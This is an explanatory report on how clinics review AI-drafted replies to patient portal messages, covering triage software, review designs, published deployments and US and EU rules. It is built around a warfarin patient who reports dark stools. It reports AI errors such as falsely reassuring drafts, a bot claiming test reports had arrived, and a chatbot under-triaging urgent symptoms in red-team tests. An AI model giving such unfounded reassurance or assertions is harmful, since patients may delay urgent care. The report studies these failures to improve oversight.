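# Clinician review of AI-drafted health advice: how messages are sorted, how thresholds are set and which errors get through

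## How AI-drafted health advice reaches a clinician for review

AI-drafted health advice is a language model's reply to a patient's question, which a clinician may send, edit or discard. Its usual setting is the patient portal, the secure website or app through which patients write to their care team. Nearly 90% of health systems in the United States now have a portal, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025). The drafts wait in a review queue, which in most clinics is the staff's electronic inbox. Some telehealth companies let the AI conduct a whole consultation, which a clinician then checks. A clinician can check advice before or after release, the point at which the advice becomes visible to the patient. Clinicians check portal drafts before release.

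### Why clinics turned to drafts

Between 2020 and 2025, the number of portal messages per patient rose by 153%, according to NYU Langone Health, whose researchers analyzed records from 2,067 hospitals and 47,100 clinics that use Epic, the largest American vendor of electronic health records. AJMC's *Patient Portal Messages Outpace Office Visits* (2026) reports that the average active patient went from 0.99 messages a year to 2.50. The total number of messages rose faster, because the number of active patients in Epic's records also grew, from 94 million to 140 million. Some of that growth presumably reflects new Epic customers, so the per-patient rate is the better guide for a single clinic. Office visits also rose, by 17%, while telephone calls fell by only 6%.

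Few clinics had set aside time for patient messages. In the American Medical Association's *Can non-physician care team members respond to patient messages?*, a Cleveland Clinic physician says that messages take an average of 2.32 minutes each and that a busy doctor gets 20 to 40 a day. That makes roughly 45 to 90 minutes of daily work, much of it unpaid.

Drafting inside the health record began in April 2023. Microsoft (2023) announced with Epic that UC San Diego Health, UW Health in Wisconsin and Stanford Health Care were among the first to deploy software that drafts replies automatically. Epic's chief executive later told customers that 150 health systems and medical groups were generating a million drafts a month, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic touts new AI applications to streamline charting*. By March 2026 more than 85% of Epic's customers were using some of its AI, including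 tools other than message drafting, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). The editorial that accompanied the NYU study in June 2026 called for evaluation of AI drafting and triage before widespread adoption, AJMC reports, but many health systems were already using AI drafting by then.

### From arrival to draft

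Suppose a 71-year-old man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, writes to his clinic on a Tuesday evening to ask for a refill. He adds that his stools have been dark since the weekend and that he thinks the iron tablets he started last month are probably the cause. Systems that would handle a message like this already exist.

The patient may well be right about the iron. Iron pills can blacken the stools, as can blueberries and medicines that contain bismuth, according to UF Health's *Black or Tarry Stools*. But black or tarry stools most often indicate bleeding in the stomach, the small intestine or the right side of the colon, and a blood thinner makes bleeding more dangerous. *Blood Thinner Pills*, from the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, tells patients on these drugs to call the doctor immediately if their bowel movements look like tar. HealthLink BC, a Canadian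 health information service, tells them to call at once or seek immediate care. This patient wrote "dark", which may or may not mean tar-like, and put it below a refill request. People do send such messages through portals, and *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that patients' uncertainty about what counts as "non-urgent" is a recurring problem.

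A patient's message first goes to a pool, an inbox that several people share. At Emory Healthcare in Georgia, each department has one clinical pool and one administrative pool, and the patient's last visit determines which department receives the message (Snider, 2026, *Less Typing and Forwarding, More Caring*). A few years ago, automated triage was not widely used, and clinicians answered messages roughly in the order they arrived, according to *Large language model triaging of simulated nephrology patient inbox messages*.

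Software then sorts the message. Emory uses one model to flag urgent messages, about 3% of the total, and another to assign each message one or more of 16 categories, such as medication, results or scheduling. Kaiser Permanente in Northern California trained its sorting software on more than 20,000 messages labelled by experienced triage nurses. In *Content of Patient Electronic Messages to Physicians in a Large Integrated System*, Liu, Kaercher and colleagues (2024) examined 4.7 million messages from five months of 2023 and found that 7.6% were labelled "emergent". Nearly 150,000 had both the "emergent" and medication labels, as our message should. We can infer little from the gap between 3% and 7.6% about how sick either group of patients was, because the software, the patients and the definition of urgency all differ.

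Sorting also determines who sees a message. At Kaiser, regional staff resolved 31.9% of the messages they evaluated before these reached the individual physician's inbox. Emory sends administrative categories straight to the administrative pool. In one neurology clinic, the share of messages the clinical pool handled within 24 hours fell from 75% to 64% after this routing began. Snider explains that the quick messages no longer went to the clinical pool, and those that remained often needed a nurse to assess the patient by phone.

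Next the software gathers data from the chart. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) evaluated Stanford's 2023 pilot, in which a cheaper model than GPT-4 sorted each message into one of four categories (general, results, medications or paperwork). The category determined which prompt was used but did not indicate urgency. The prompt contained the patient's message, a few fields such as age, department and allergies, and the last clinic note. GPT-4 then wrote the draft. Emory's newer version builds the prompt from "snippets", which are short instructions or pieces of chart data that the software includes when their category applies. A message filed under both medication and results gets the snippets for both.

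A draft can be no better informed than the information selected for the model. *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024) describes one helpful and one unhelpful draft seen by clinicians at the University of Colorado. One patient wrote about "knuckle swallow in the morning", and the model, which had the last progress note, produced a sensible reply about swollen knuckles and rheumatoid arthritis. Another patient described a thin yellowish discharge from one nostril. The draft reply raised the possibility of a spinal fluid leak and urged an appointment as soon as possible. This might have suited a neurosurgery clinic, but it was not clinically relevant in the clinic that received it, and the model had no information about the clinic's specialty.

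Some messages get no draft. Stanford excluded messages that were not in English, had an attachment, such as a photograph, or came from a proxy, such as a daughter writing for her father. Drafts were available for 75% of the 12,844 messages that clinicians answered during the pilot.

Suppose the last clinic note for the man on warfarin recommends iron for a mild deficiency. A plausible draft would thank him for writing, explain that iron tablets often darken the stools and that this is harmless, and promise to see to the refill. The draft is fluent and kind, and the remark about iron is generally true, but it contains no question about bleeding and no instruction to call. Prompts can make that kind of gap more likely. When Emory moved to GPT-5.1 in April 2026, the drafts tended to include guidance about symptoms that might get worse, and the team wrote an instruction to leave out precautionary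 urgent or emergency advice unless another instruction calls for it. There is a case for this, since people soon stop noticing a warning that appears at the foot of every reply, but it means the reviewer has to add the warning when one is needed.

### Send, edit, start afresh or pick up the phone

The clinician sees the message and the draft together. At Stanford, the screen offered two buttons, "start with draft" and "start blank reply". Clinicians who start with the draft can edit as much or as little of it as they like. Emory prompts the model to give only brief answers to requests to explain symptoms and to leave a row of asterisks where the clinician should add something, so an unedited draft looks unfinished.

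A message about dark stools from a patient on warfarin needs a phone call before any written reply. Under Emory's policy, when a message mentions symptoms that need investigating, staff open a telephone triage encounter and try to call the patient. Only if they cannot reach him do they send a brief message asking him to call back or take appropriate emergency action. On the phone, a nurse can ask the questions UF Health lists for such cases: what color the stools are exactly, when this started, whether every stool is like this, whether he has taken ibuprofen, and whether he has pain or has vomited blood.

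If the clinician uses the draft, it is sent when she presses send. Colorado's outgoing drafts include a line saying that the text was "automatically generated and then edited by" a named clinician or staff member, and the wording is the same regardless of how much that person changed.

### Who may decide what

The AMA points out that no US federal regulation requires physicians to handle portal messages themselves, and clinics divide the work in different ways. In the interviews for *Inbox message prioritization and management approaches in primary care*, medical assistants were the clinical team members most likely to help with the inbox.

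A medical assistant can process the refill paperwork, schedule a visit and pass the message on. Whether she may judge its urgency depends on the state and the protocol. The New York State Board for Medicine's *Utilization of Medical Assistants* (2010), revised in 2023, puts triage first on its list of tasks that unlicensed staff may not perform, and it counts medical assistants as unlicensed even when a national body has certified them. The Doctors Company's *The Role of the Medical Assistant in Your Office Practice*, guidance from a malpractice insurer, reserves telephone advice for physicians and qualified licensed staff such as registered nurses. TMLT, an insurer in Texas, is more permissive and lets assistants communicate with patients through the portal if protocols determine how acute the concern is. Under a careful reading of this guidance, the assistant would match "warfarin" and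 "dark stools" to a written list and hand the message to a nurse at once, without judging the role of the iron.

The triage nurse can call the patient, assess him, direct him to the emergency department under the clinic's protocol, or decide that the message can wait for the physician. Escalation means passing a message to a more qualified person, or to faster care than it would otherwise get. The nurse's job is difficult because she receives every message, including questions outside a nurse's authority. *The Effects of an Online Patient Portal* describes an oncology clinic where one nurse, assigned to "in-basket management", read, triaged and answered incoming messages, while the physicians had no duty to check them. A colleague of hers complained that "a lot of things that are coming in, we can't address."

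The physician, or a nurse practitioner or physician assistant authorized to prescribe, decides whether to stop the warfarin, order blood tests or accept iron as the explanation.

Health systems differ in which staff can see the drafts. Colorado showed them to medical assistants as well as to nurses and physicians. Emory limits them to physicians, advanced practice providers and nursing staff, who must first complete training, pass a quiz and attest that they understand the AI's limitations. Emory's rule looks safer for clinical questions, because someone who isn't allowed to assess symptoms is badly placed to tell whether a draft's assessment is correct.

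### Two separate judgments: urgency and error

Every queue of this kind depends on estimates of how urgent the patient's message is and how likely the AI's answer is to be wrong, and the two are easy to confuse.

The dark-stools message is urgent whatever the draft contains. Even if the model had correctly written "please call us now, and go to the emergency department if you feel faint", the man would still have been in danger if nobody opened the draft until Thursday. Suppose he writes a month later to ask what he can take for a sore knee. That message isn't urgent, but a draft recommending ibuprofen could do him serious harm, since common brands of it are among the drugs that the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality tells patients on blood thinners to discuss with a doctor or pharmacist first. An urgency model would not be expected to flag the knee message, so if the clinic relies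 on that model to decide which drafts to read carefully, a clinician will only glance at this one.

A clinician must review a draft sooner when the message is urgent and more closely when the risk of error is higher. Emory uses separate software to flag urgent messages and to draft replies, so the lack of a flag is not evidence that a draft is sound.

The same vocabulary serves for both judgments.

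| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | The share of truly urgent messages, or truly faulty drafts, that the system flags | If 100 patients on warfarin report dark stools and the software flags 80 of them, its sensitivity for such messages is 80%. |
| Specificity | The share of non-urgent messages, or sound drafts, that the system correctly leaves unflagged | If 100 patients on warfarin ask only for a refill and the software leaves 95 unflagged, its specificity for such messages is 95%. |
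| Under-triage | Giving a message less urgency than it needs | The software files the man's message as a refill request, and the dark stools wait two days. |
| Over-triage | Giving a message more urgency than it needs | He asks whether to take his iron with food, and the word "warfarin" in his message sends it to the top of the nurse's list. |
| Automation bias | The tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to overlook what it leaves out | A nurse who knows that iron darkens the stools sends the reassuring draft without opening his medication list. |

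Whether a message is truly urgent depends on what could be known when it arrived. Even if tests later show that the iron was to blame, the message was urgent on Tuesday evening, because nobody could have known that then. A clinic that scores its software against final diagnoses will count the flag as a false alarm and may tune the software to stop flagging similar messages.

When software gives each message a score, the triage threshold is the score above which the clinic escalates the message or holds it for review. In other systems, the threshold may be a simple rule, such as "any mention of bleeding". Lowering the threshold score catches more patients like this one but also interrupts the nurse more often.

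Two further measures describe the reviewers. The draft use rate is the share of replies for which the clinician starts from the AI draft, about a fifth in Stanford's pilot. The detection rate is the share of faulty drafts that a reviewer corrects or discards before release. A low draft use rate can mean that clinicians are vigilant or that they ignore nearly every draft without reading it. A clinic can test whether reviewers notice mistakes by planting seeded errors, which are deliberate faults in drafts, and recording who catches them. The clinic removes these faults before the text can reach a patient.

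## Choosing what a clinician must see before the patient does

In several working systems, the clinician sees a faulty draft only after the patient does, or never. In the strictest systems, a clinician approves every reply before it is sent. Slightly looser ones let the AI ask questions but leave all the advice to a clinician. Others hold back only the replies that software flags, or send everything immediately and have someone check it afterwards. It is hard to say which of these last two designs is safer, because flagging leaves most replies unreviewed, while checking afterwards means patients can read any mistake before a reviewer does.

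### Approving every reply

At Stanford, Emory and Colorado, a clinician with access to the patient's chart sees every AI-drafted portal reply before it is sent. Nobody has to retract advice that a patient may already have followed, but patients must wait until a clinician opens the message, whatever the question.

The designers of CataractBot, a WhatsApp chatbot for cataract patients at Sankara Eye Hospital in Bangalore, considered and rejected this arrangement. *CataractBot* (Ramjee, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) reports that hospital staff expected patients left waiting to phone repeatedly or look for answers online. The worry is reasonable, since a doctor there may see 50 patients and perform 10 operations in a day.

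The delay depends heavily on staffing. Alan, a French health and insurance company, keeps general practitioners on call for a medical chat service. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) reports that, without AI, these doctors replied to patients in a median of 4.8 minutes. A clinic whose doctors answer messages between visits will take longer.

### Intake by AI, advice from a clinician

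Here the software interviews the patient and proposes a diagnosis and plan to the clinician. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the purest version, Google's experimental g-AMIE, in which the patient gets no individual advice until a physician authorizes it.

K Health, an American company that builds clinical AI and runs clinics jointly with health systems, shows patients some of the AI's output before a doctor sees it. At Cedars-Sinai Connect, its virtual clinic with the Los Angeles health system Cedars-Sinai, a patient answers about 25 questions in five minutes. The app then shows her possible explanations for her symptoms, which are close to a diagnosis. Suggestions about drugs, tests and referrals go only to the physician. Every patient can then have a video visit, and K Health (2025) says that a human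 doctor makes the final determination.

The software also estimates how likely the patient is to need an emergency department. When the probability falls in a middle range, it suggests that the physician consider an emergency referral and withholds everything else, leaving the doctor to judge the unclear cases. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) reports that this happened in 133 of 639 visits with complete records (about a fifth) during one month of 2024. The article calls the range "intermediate" but gives no numbers for it, so another clinic could not copy the rule from this article alone.

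The study then compared the AI's first recommendations with the treating physicians' final decisions in 461 other visits, all for respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye or dental symptoms. Experienced physicians rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of visits and the treating physicians' decisions optimal in 67.1%. They rated 2.8% of the AI's recommendations and 4.6% of the treating physicians' decisions as potentially harmful.

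Several things weaken this result. K Health paid for the study, its employees helped grade the recommendations, and the graders knew which ones came from the AI. The sample also left out the fifth of visits in which the software had withheld its advice, which were the hardest cases for it.

The more serious gap for anyone designing a review queue is that nobody knows whether the physicians read the AI's suggestions, which they had to scroll down to find. A Cedars-Sinai executive who co-led the study calls this its "major uncertainty" in Cedars-Sinai's *Artificial Intelligence Has Potential to Aid Physician Decisions During Virtual Urgent Care* (2025). The study therefore compares doctors with software but doesn't measure how well they check its suggestions.

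It does give some reasons to keep the visit. Where graders preferred the physician, the patient had sometimes told a different story on video than in the questionnaire, or the doctor could see something the questionnaire had missed, such as a burst blood vessel in the eye. Rarer conditions are another reason. In an earlier K Health study of 102,059 visits, the AI never suggested 12 of 71 less common diagnoses, according to *Complexities and Questions Toward Artificial Intelligence for Diagnostic Support*, a commentary on the study. The clinician's diagnosis appeared somewhere on the AI's list 84.2% of the time, but *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, points out that the clinicians could see the list, so the figure measures agreement and not accuracy.

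K Health says its system has cut waits "from weeks to minutes". Mass General Brigham in Boston runs a similar service with 12 physicians and an AI intake tool. One patient there says in an article in POZ, a health magazine, that she waited a day or two for her video visit. She had previously been told to expect a two-year wait. AI intake shortens each consultation, but every patient still needs one, so the number of doctors limits how many patients get advice.

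### Holding only the flagged replies

ASHABot answers questions from India's community health workers, known as ASHAs. They get three to four weeks of initial training and look after about 1,000 people each. The health workers read the bot's replies and act on them in patients' homes. The bot draws its answers from government manuals and other documents that doctors have vetted. If it finds no answer there, it replies "I don't know" and forwards the question to several auxiliary nurse-midwives, who supervise the ASHAs. Once three of them have sent relevant answers, the software sends the majority view to the health worker. If the answers are tied, it sends the question to more nurse-midwives.

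The vote is a sensible precaution, since the nurse-midwives have only 18 months of training, but it rarely produced an answer. In *ASHABot*, Ramjee, Meena and colleagues (2024) followed 20 ASHAs and 15 nurse-midwives in Rajasthan for 107 days. The ASHAs sent 1,612 clinical messages. The bot forwarded 264 of them to the nurse-midwives, who reached a consensus on 19. Those answers took an average of 59 hours, by which time the ASHAs had usually found the information elsewhere. The nurse-midwives were not paid for this work, ignored most of the requests, and told interviewers they worried about the workload and about being held accountable for their answers.

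ASHABot's flag depends on whether the bot can find an answer, not on whether the answer is right or the topic dangerous, and faster responses from nurse-midwives would not fix this. In a pilot, field workers asked 374 questions and judged nine of the bot's answers inaccurate. The live system would have sent answers like those without review, because the bot had not replied "I don't know". Three of the nine came from discrepancies in the government's own documents, such as inconsistent doses.

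K Health's newer product, PatientGPT, flags messages by type of question instead. Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut began offering it to tens of thousands of patients in April 2026 (Palmer, 2026, *Hospitals roll out chatbots, looking to reclaim their role*). PatientGPT answers general medical questions immediately, using the patient's record. When patients describe their own symptoms, as they did about a third of the time in early testing, it switches to an intake mode that draws on fixed clinical flowcharts. It then directs the patient to an emergency room, urgent care, a telehealth visit or a primary care doctor. If the case looks urgent, it answers no further questions.

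No clinician approves that direction before the patient sees it. A clinician monitored all 400 conversations in a pilot. After launch, clinicians were expected to review about 20 random conversations a day, while a second AI agent reviewed every conversation. Twenty reviews would cover half the conversations at a service that has 40 a day, but only 0.5% at one that has 4,000. K Health's founder said the pilot revealed no apparent safety issues, but deliberate attempts to make the chatbot fail in high-risk scenarios succeeded 8.5% of the time, and in some of those failures it under-triaged urgent symptoms.

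Hartford and K Health have not published PatientGPT's escalation rules. In a statement reproduced in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *DAILY NEWS CLIP* (2026), Hartford promises escalation to clinicians "whenever ambiguity or risk persists" but does not specify which symptoms count. Even so, the product has spread to New Jersey, where Atlantic Health (2026) launched its own version in August.

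Flagging is attractive because it saves staff time. Included Health, an American virtual care company, says that a new risk classifier cut the number of standard-risk questions going immediately to its staff by 65%. The software routed 80% of questions appropriately and failed to trigger its guardrail in 1.7% of high-risk cases. The company adds that the AI still directed the patients in those cases to appropriate care. If it had not, no clinician would have had a chance to step in before the patient read the reply.

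### Releasing first and checking afterwards

Alan's chat agent, Mo, releases its replies immediately, but software first filters out conversations that are out of scope. Over three weeks in autumn 2024, the software excluded 640 of 1,566 conversations (41%) because they involved insurance or administrative matters or showed signs of mental distress. Lizée and colleagues give psychological emergencies as an example of what switches Mo off, but they do not publish a full list or say whether chest pain, for instance, would also do so.

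Patients whose questions are in scope can choose between Mo and waiting for a doctor. Mo's messages appear immediately, and a general practitioner must rate each one within 15 minutes. She can hide a message, but must then take over the conversation. In urgent cases, she can contact the patient directly. When the conversation ends, she reviews all of it and writes to the patient herself.

Alan tested this in a randomized trial, offering Mo to 474 patients and keeping 452 as controls. Of the 340 who accepted, 298 finished their conversations. The mean rating of the service was 4.58 out of 5 among patients offered Mo and 4.42 among controls, though only a fifth of patients gave ratings. The doctors hid three of Mo's 1,265 messages and rated another 45 poor. They found potentially dangerous inaccuracies in one conversation but judged no conversation dangerous overall.

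This is encouraging, but the trial was small, Alan's employees ran it, and Alan's own doctors rated the conversations. Even if the ratings are correct, finding no dangerous conversations among 298 is compatible with a true rate of about one in 100.

The 15-minute limit also means that a whole exchange could be over before the doctor had to rate the first message, because patients in the Mo group typically replied in about a minute and Mo sent roughly four messages per conversation. In that case, the effective safeguard is the doctor's closing message. Not waiting for a doctor saved under five minutes per reply, which seems a modest gain for the added risk.

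In a stricter variant, a physician watches the chat live. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) did this for 100 primary care patients who talked to AMIE, the Google system that g-AMIE is based on. The physicians never had to stop a conversation, but the study excluded pregnant patients, mental health complaints and emergencies. Live supervision occupies a physician for the whole chat, so it suits a trial better than a busy clinic.

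CataractBot allows a much longer gap between answer and review. GPT-4 classifies each question as medical or logistical and answers from documents that the hospital has approved. The patient sees the answer within about ten seconds, marked with a question mark. The operating doctor then reviews medical answers, and a patient coordinator reviews logistical ones. A green tick replaces the question mark on confirmed answers, and a red cross replaces it on rejected ones until they are corrected. If the reviewer hasn't responded within three hours, the question also goes to a second reviewer. The published design has no separate route for urgent symptoms.

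In *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment*, Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues (2024) analyzed 24 weeks of use by 318 patients and relatives. Verification took an average of 160 minutes. Of 1,797 answers sent for checking, reviewers marked 76% accurate and complete and rejected 319. Nearly half of the rejected answers were "I don't know", which does little harm. The other 174 or so, about one in ten of all answers sent for checking, gave patients information that a reviewer later judged wrong or incomplete.

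Many of the corrections only added detail or reflected a doctor's own preference, so the one-in-ten figure overstates the danger. But some false answers could stop a patient from asking again. One patient wrote only "Reports?" and the bot replied that the surgical team already had the test reports, which it had no way of knowing. Patients also asked the most questions on the day before surgery, when a correction that arrives hours late may be no use.

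If the hospital had held every answer until someone verified it, patients would not have received those 174 replies. But they would have waited more than two and a half hours, on average, for the far larger number of sound ones. Some answers would never have been sent, because the reviewers never verified 1.3% of medical answers and 25% of logistical ones. Sending answers before review is defensible for questions about diet or bathing after surgery when the bot sticks to the hospital's own documents, but it would be hard to defend for questions about sudden loss of vision.

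### Matching the arrangement to the question

A clinic can handle different kinds of messages differently. *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap*, a 2026 proposal for follow-up care after hospital, sends billing and appointment questions to non-clinical staff. Messages that match a fixed list of dangers, including chest pain, severe bleeding and suicidal thoughts, go straight to a clinician with no AI reply. Such a list catches only the dangers it names. The message from the man on warfarin who mentioned dark stools might not match "severe bleeding", so a person or a program needs to ask him more questions.

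AI alone cannot yet safely judge cases like his. Mount Sinai researchers tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health assistant, on 60 clinician-written scenarios, and it failed on 48% of emergencies, according to TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy*. It recognized textbook strokes but advised some patients with impending respiratory failure to see a physician within 24 to 48 hours, Medical Economics reports. Its suicide-crisis banner sometimes failed to appear when users described specific plans. Instructing a model to be careful may not be enough. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) cites earlier research in which raters judged more than a third of replies inappropriate even though the prompt encouraged a proper response to suicide risk.

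Whether a clinician should first review messages about test results is more debatable. PatientGPT already gives patients plain-language lab results, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Hartford HealthCare, K Health launch PatientGPT*. Explaining what a test measures seems safe to automate, but telling a patient what her own abnormal result means is individual advice.

No trial has compared the arrangements directly, so the matches below are judgments based on this evidence. A message that fits two rows belongs in the one with more human involvement. For example, a refill request that mentions dark stools is treated as a report of a new symptom.

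| Kind of question | Arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | Release at once if the software can see the calendar; otherwise send to office staff | Mistakes are usually easy to correct, and CataractBot, which had no access to schedules, could not tell patients when to come in. |
| Refill | A clinician approves before release | Most refills can wait a few hours, and the chart may reveal an interaction that the patient doesn't know about. |
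| Test result | Release general explanations at once; a clinician approves anything about the patient's own result | The same number can be harmless in one patient and alarming in another. |
| New symptom | AI takes the history and a clinician gives the advice; signs of an emergency trigger an immediate call | The first message often lacks the facts that decide urgency, and K Health's physicians sometimes heard a different story on video. |
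| Mental health crisis | No AI-written reply; show a crisis line at once and alert a person immediately | Models have misjudged suicide risk, and Alan switches Mo off in these cases. |

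## What the law asks of the clinician who signs

A clinician's approval can change the legal status of an AI draft even if she edits nothing. In California, a clinic need not tell the patient that AI wrote a message if a clinician has approved it. In Illinois, a therapist may not use AI to generate a treatment plan unless she reviews and approves the plan. The European Union and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) mostly regulate the software, and their rules concern whether a person can check it. None of these authorities sets a minimum time for reading a draft or requires the reviewer to open the patient's chart.

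### California: approval removes the label

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) took effect on January 1, 2025. It applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to communicate with patients about clinical information. These messages must include a disclaimer that AI generated them and clear instructions for reaching a human, but messages about billing or appointments are exempt.

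The duty doesn't apply if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message. The exemption was already in the bill by the summer of 2024, when the Medical Board of California (2024) supported it. The law doesn't define "read and reviewed", so the exemption appears to cover a nurse who reads a draft once in ten seconds as well as one who checks it against the medication list.

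The exemption, as Legalfina's *Section § 1339.75* reproduces it, also does not specify when the review must happen. The law firm Duane Morris reads it as requiring review before the message is sent, which is the sensible reading because a later check does not help a patient who has already acted on an unlabelled message. On this reading, Stanford's portal replies need no label, but a Californian version of Alan's chat service, where doctors check messages after patients see them, would need one. A reply that only a medical assistant had checked would probably need one too.

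AB 3030 lists no penalties of its own. Physicians who break it answer to the state medical boards, and clinics face the usual enforcement against license holders, according to JD Supra's *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers*.

The exemption makes some sense, because a message that a nurse has checked and corrected is effectively her own. But a clinic gets the same exemption whether the nurse reviews the message carefully or carelessly, and the patient can't tell which happened. If the nurse barely read it, the patient has also lost the label that might have prompted her to read the advice more carefully.

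A second California law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, puts a duty on the employer. According to GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), which carries the enacted text, clinics must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when AI output informs a patient's care. The law covers AI recommendations about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. That seems to include an urgency score, or a draft telling a patient that his iron tablets explain his dark stools. The law exempts reminders and other messages that involve no professional judgment.

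Legislators softened this bill before passing it. The April 2026 version, summarized in the California Assembly's *AB 1979* (2026), would have prohibited clinical decisions based solely on the software's output and required professionals to exercise independent judgment when reviewing and approving those decisions. The final law protects a clinician's ability to exercise that judgment but doesn't require her to do so. It does apply to the employer who sets her workload, so a nurse whose quota leaves her ten seconds per draft could argue that her employer hasn't taken reasonable steps, although the law sets no minimum review time.

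AB 1979 also bars clinics from letting AI independently perform any clinical function that legally requires a license, or from letting it instruct unlicensed staff in performing one. If assessing symptoms is such a function, a clinic may not use software to tell a medical assistant that the man on warfarin can wait until Thursday. A service like PatientGPT, which directs patients to care without a clinician's approval, would have to show that giving such directions doesn't require a license.

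### Illinois: approval may not be enough

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (2025), in force since August 1, 2025, lets therapists use AI for administrative work and for supporting tasks such as keeping records, provided they retain "full responsibility" for everything the system produces. AI may not make independent therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients. It may generate treatment plans and therapeutic recommendations only with the therapist's "review and approval", a phrase the Act does not define. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

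Illinois law lets therapists use AI to draft messages about logistics, such as appointment times, but not therapeutic communication, which includes written reassurance. If a client writes that he hasn't stopped crying since Sunday, then on a strict reading his therapist may not use an AI draft to comfort him, even if she checks every word. A more lenient reading is possible because the ban on AI communicating with clients covers only direct interaction, and here the therapist reviews the draft before the client sees it. The text doesn't settle which reading is correct.

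The Act also bars therapists from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states", which seems to cover software that scans incoming messages for suicidal despair. It would be perverse if a law meant to protect therapy clients kept the most urgent messages from being flagged. A practice in Illinois should get legal advice before turning on such a filter.

The Act's definition of a licensed professional doesn't cover physicians, so its limits on how professionals may use AI don't appear to apply to a psychiatrist or family doctor who answers the same message.

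### Europe: automation bias in the statute

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, makers must enable those people to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, "remain aware" of automation bias, and override or stop the system. The FDA also discusses automation bias, but only in non-binding guidance.

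A manufacturer can meet at least part of the modest demand for awareness with training material and a warning on the screen, but it can't control whether a nurse has 60 drafts left at six in the evening. The clinic can, and Article 26 requires it to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*). "Support" might include enough time, but the article gives no measure of it. Article 14 is more specific about remote biometric identification, for which it generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

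These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed stand-alone uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A private clinic could therefore install a drafting tool in 2027 and stay outside Article 14 for years. Clinics and vendors will need to ask lawyers whether replacing the underlying language model, as Emory did in April 2026, would count as a significant change.

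Some drafting tools may not come under Article 14, because they may not count as high-risk. Medical software is high-risk if it needs an outside body's assessment before sale, as most AI-enabled medical devices do, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. A tool sold only to save typing may not be a medical device.

### The FDA: can the reviewer see the reasons?

In 2016, the US Congress excluded some decision support software from the definition of a medical device, and so from the FDA's device rules. To qualify, the software must not analyze medical images or signals such as heart tracings, and it must work with medical information and make recommendations to a health care professional. It must also let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding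 guidance whose current version dates from January 29, explains how the agency interprets these conditions.

The last condition comes closest to a definition of adequate review. The FDA's examples of acceptable software, as transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), assume a professional with "sufficient time and training" to understand the evidence behind the recommendation. The agency also recommends that the software show the relevant patient information and identify anything missing. This would help with the message about dark stools. Stanford's pilot gave the model only part of the chart, and a nurse who reads a fluent draft cannot tell from the text whether the model was given the medication list. If the draft included the note "medication list not included", she would know to check the list herself.

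The FDA doesn't think that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet this condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to check its reasoning. For example, the FDA counts software as a device if it detects a life-threatening condition such as stroke or sepsis and alerts staff. A program that searches portal messages for signs of internal bleeding looks rather similar, so the urgency filter may be more likely than the drafting tool to be regulated as a device. This is an inference, because the guidance doesn't discuss portal messages.

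Software that gives recommendations directly to patients is also a device under the guidance, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some lower-risk products. This gives vendors a commercial reason to have a clinician review the recommendations before patients see them, whether or not she catches any errors.

The table compares what each rule requires of the review itself.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Time | Competence | Access to the chart |
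|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 | In force | No standard | A health care license or certificate | No standard |
| California AB 1979 | Applies from January 1, 2027 | "Reasonable steps" to protect independent judgment | A health care license or certificate | No standard |
| Illinois therapy law | In force | No standard | A license to provide therapy | No standard |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | No standard beyond "necessary support" | Necessary competence, training and authority | No standard, but the reviewer must be able to interpret the output |
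| FDA guidance | Current but non-binding | Enough to review the basis of the advice | Enough training to understand that basis | The software should show relevant patient data and what is missing |

Regulators can be more exact, as Utah was when it specified how much physician review its AI prescribing pilots required.

### Who answers for the harm

Suppose a nurse sends the draft that blames the iron tablets, and two days later the man on warfarin is in hospital with a bleeding ulcer. He could have a claim against the nurse, her employer or the software company, and perhaps all three. The details vary by state and country, but the claims generally follow ordinary negligence and product law.

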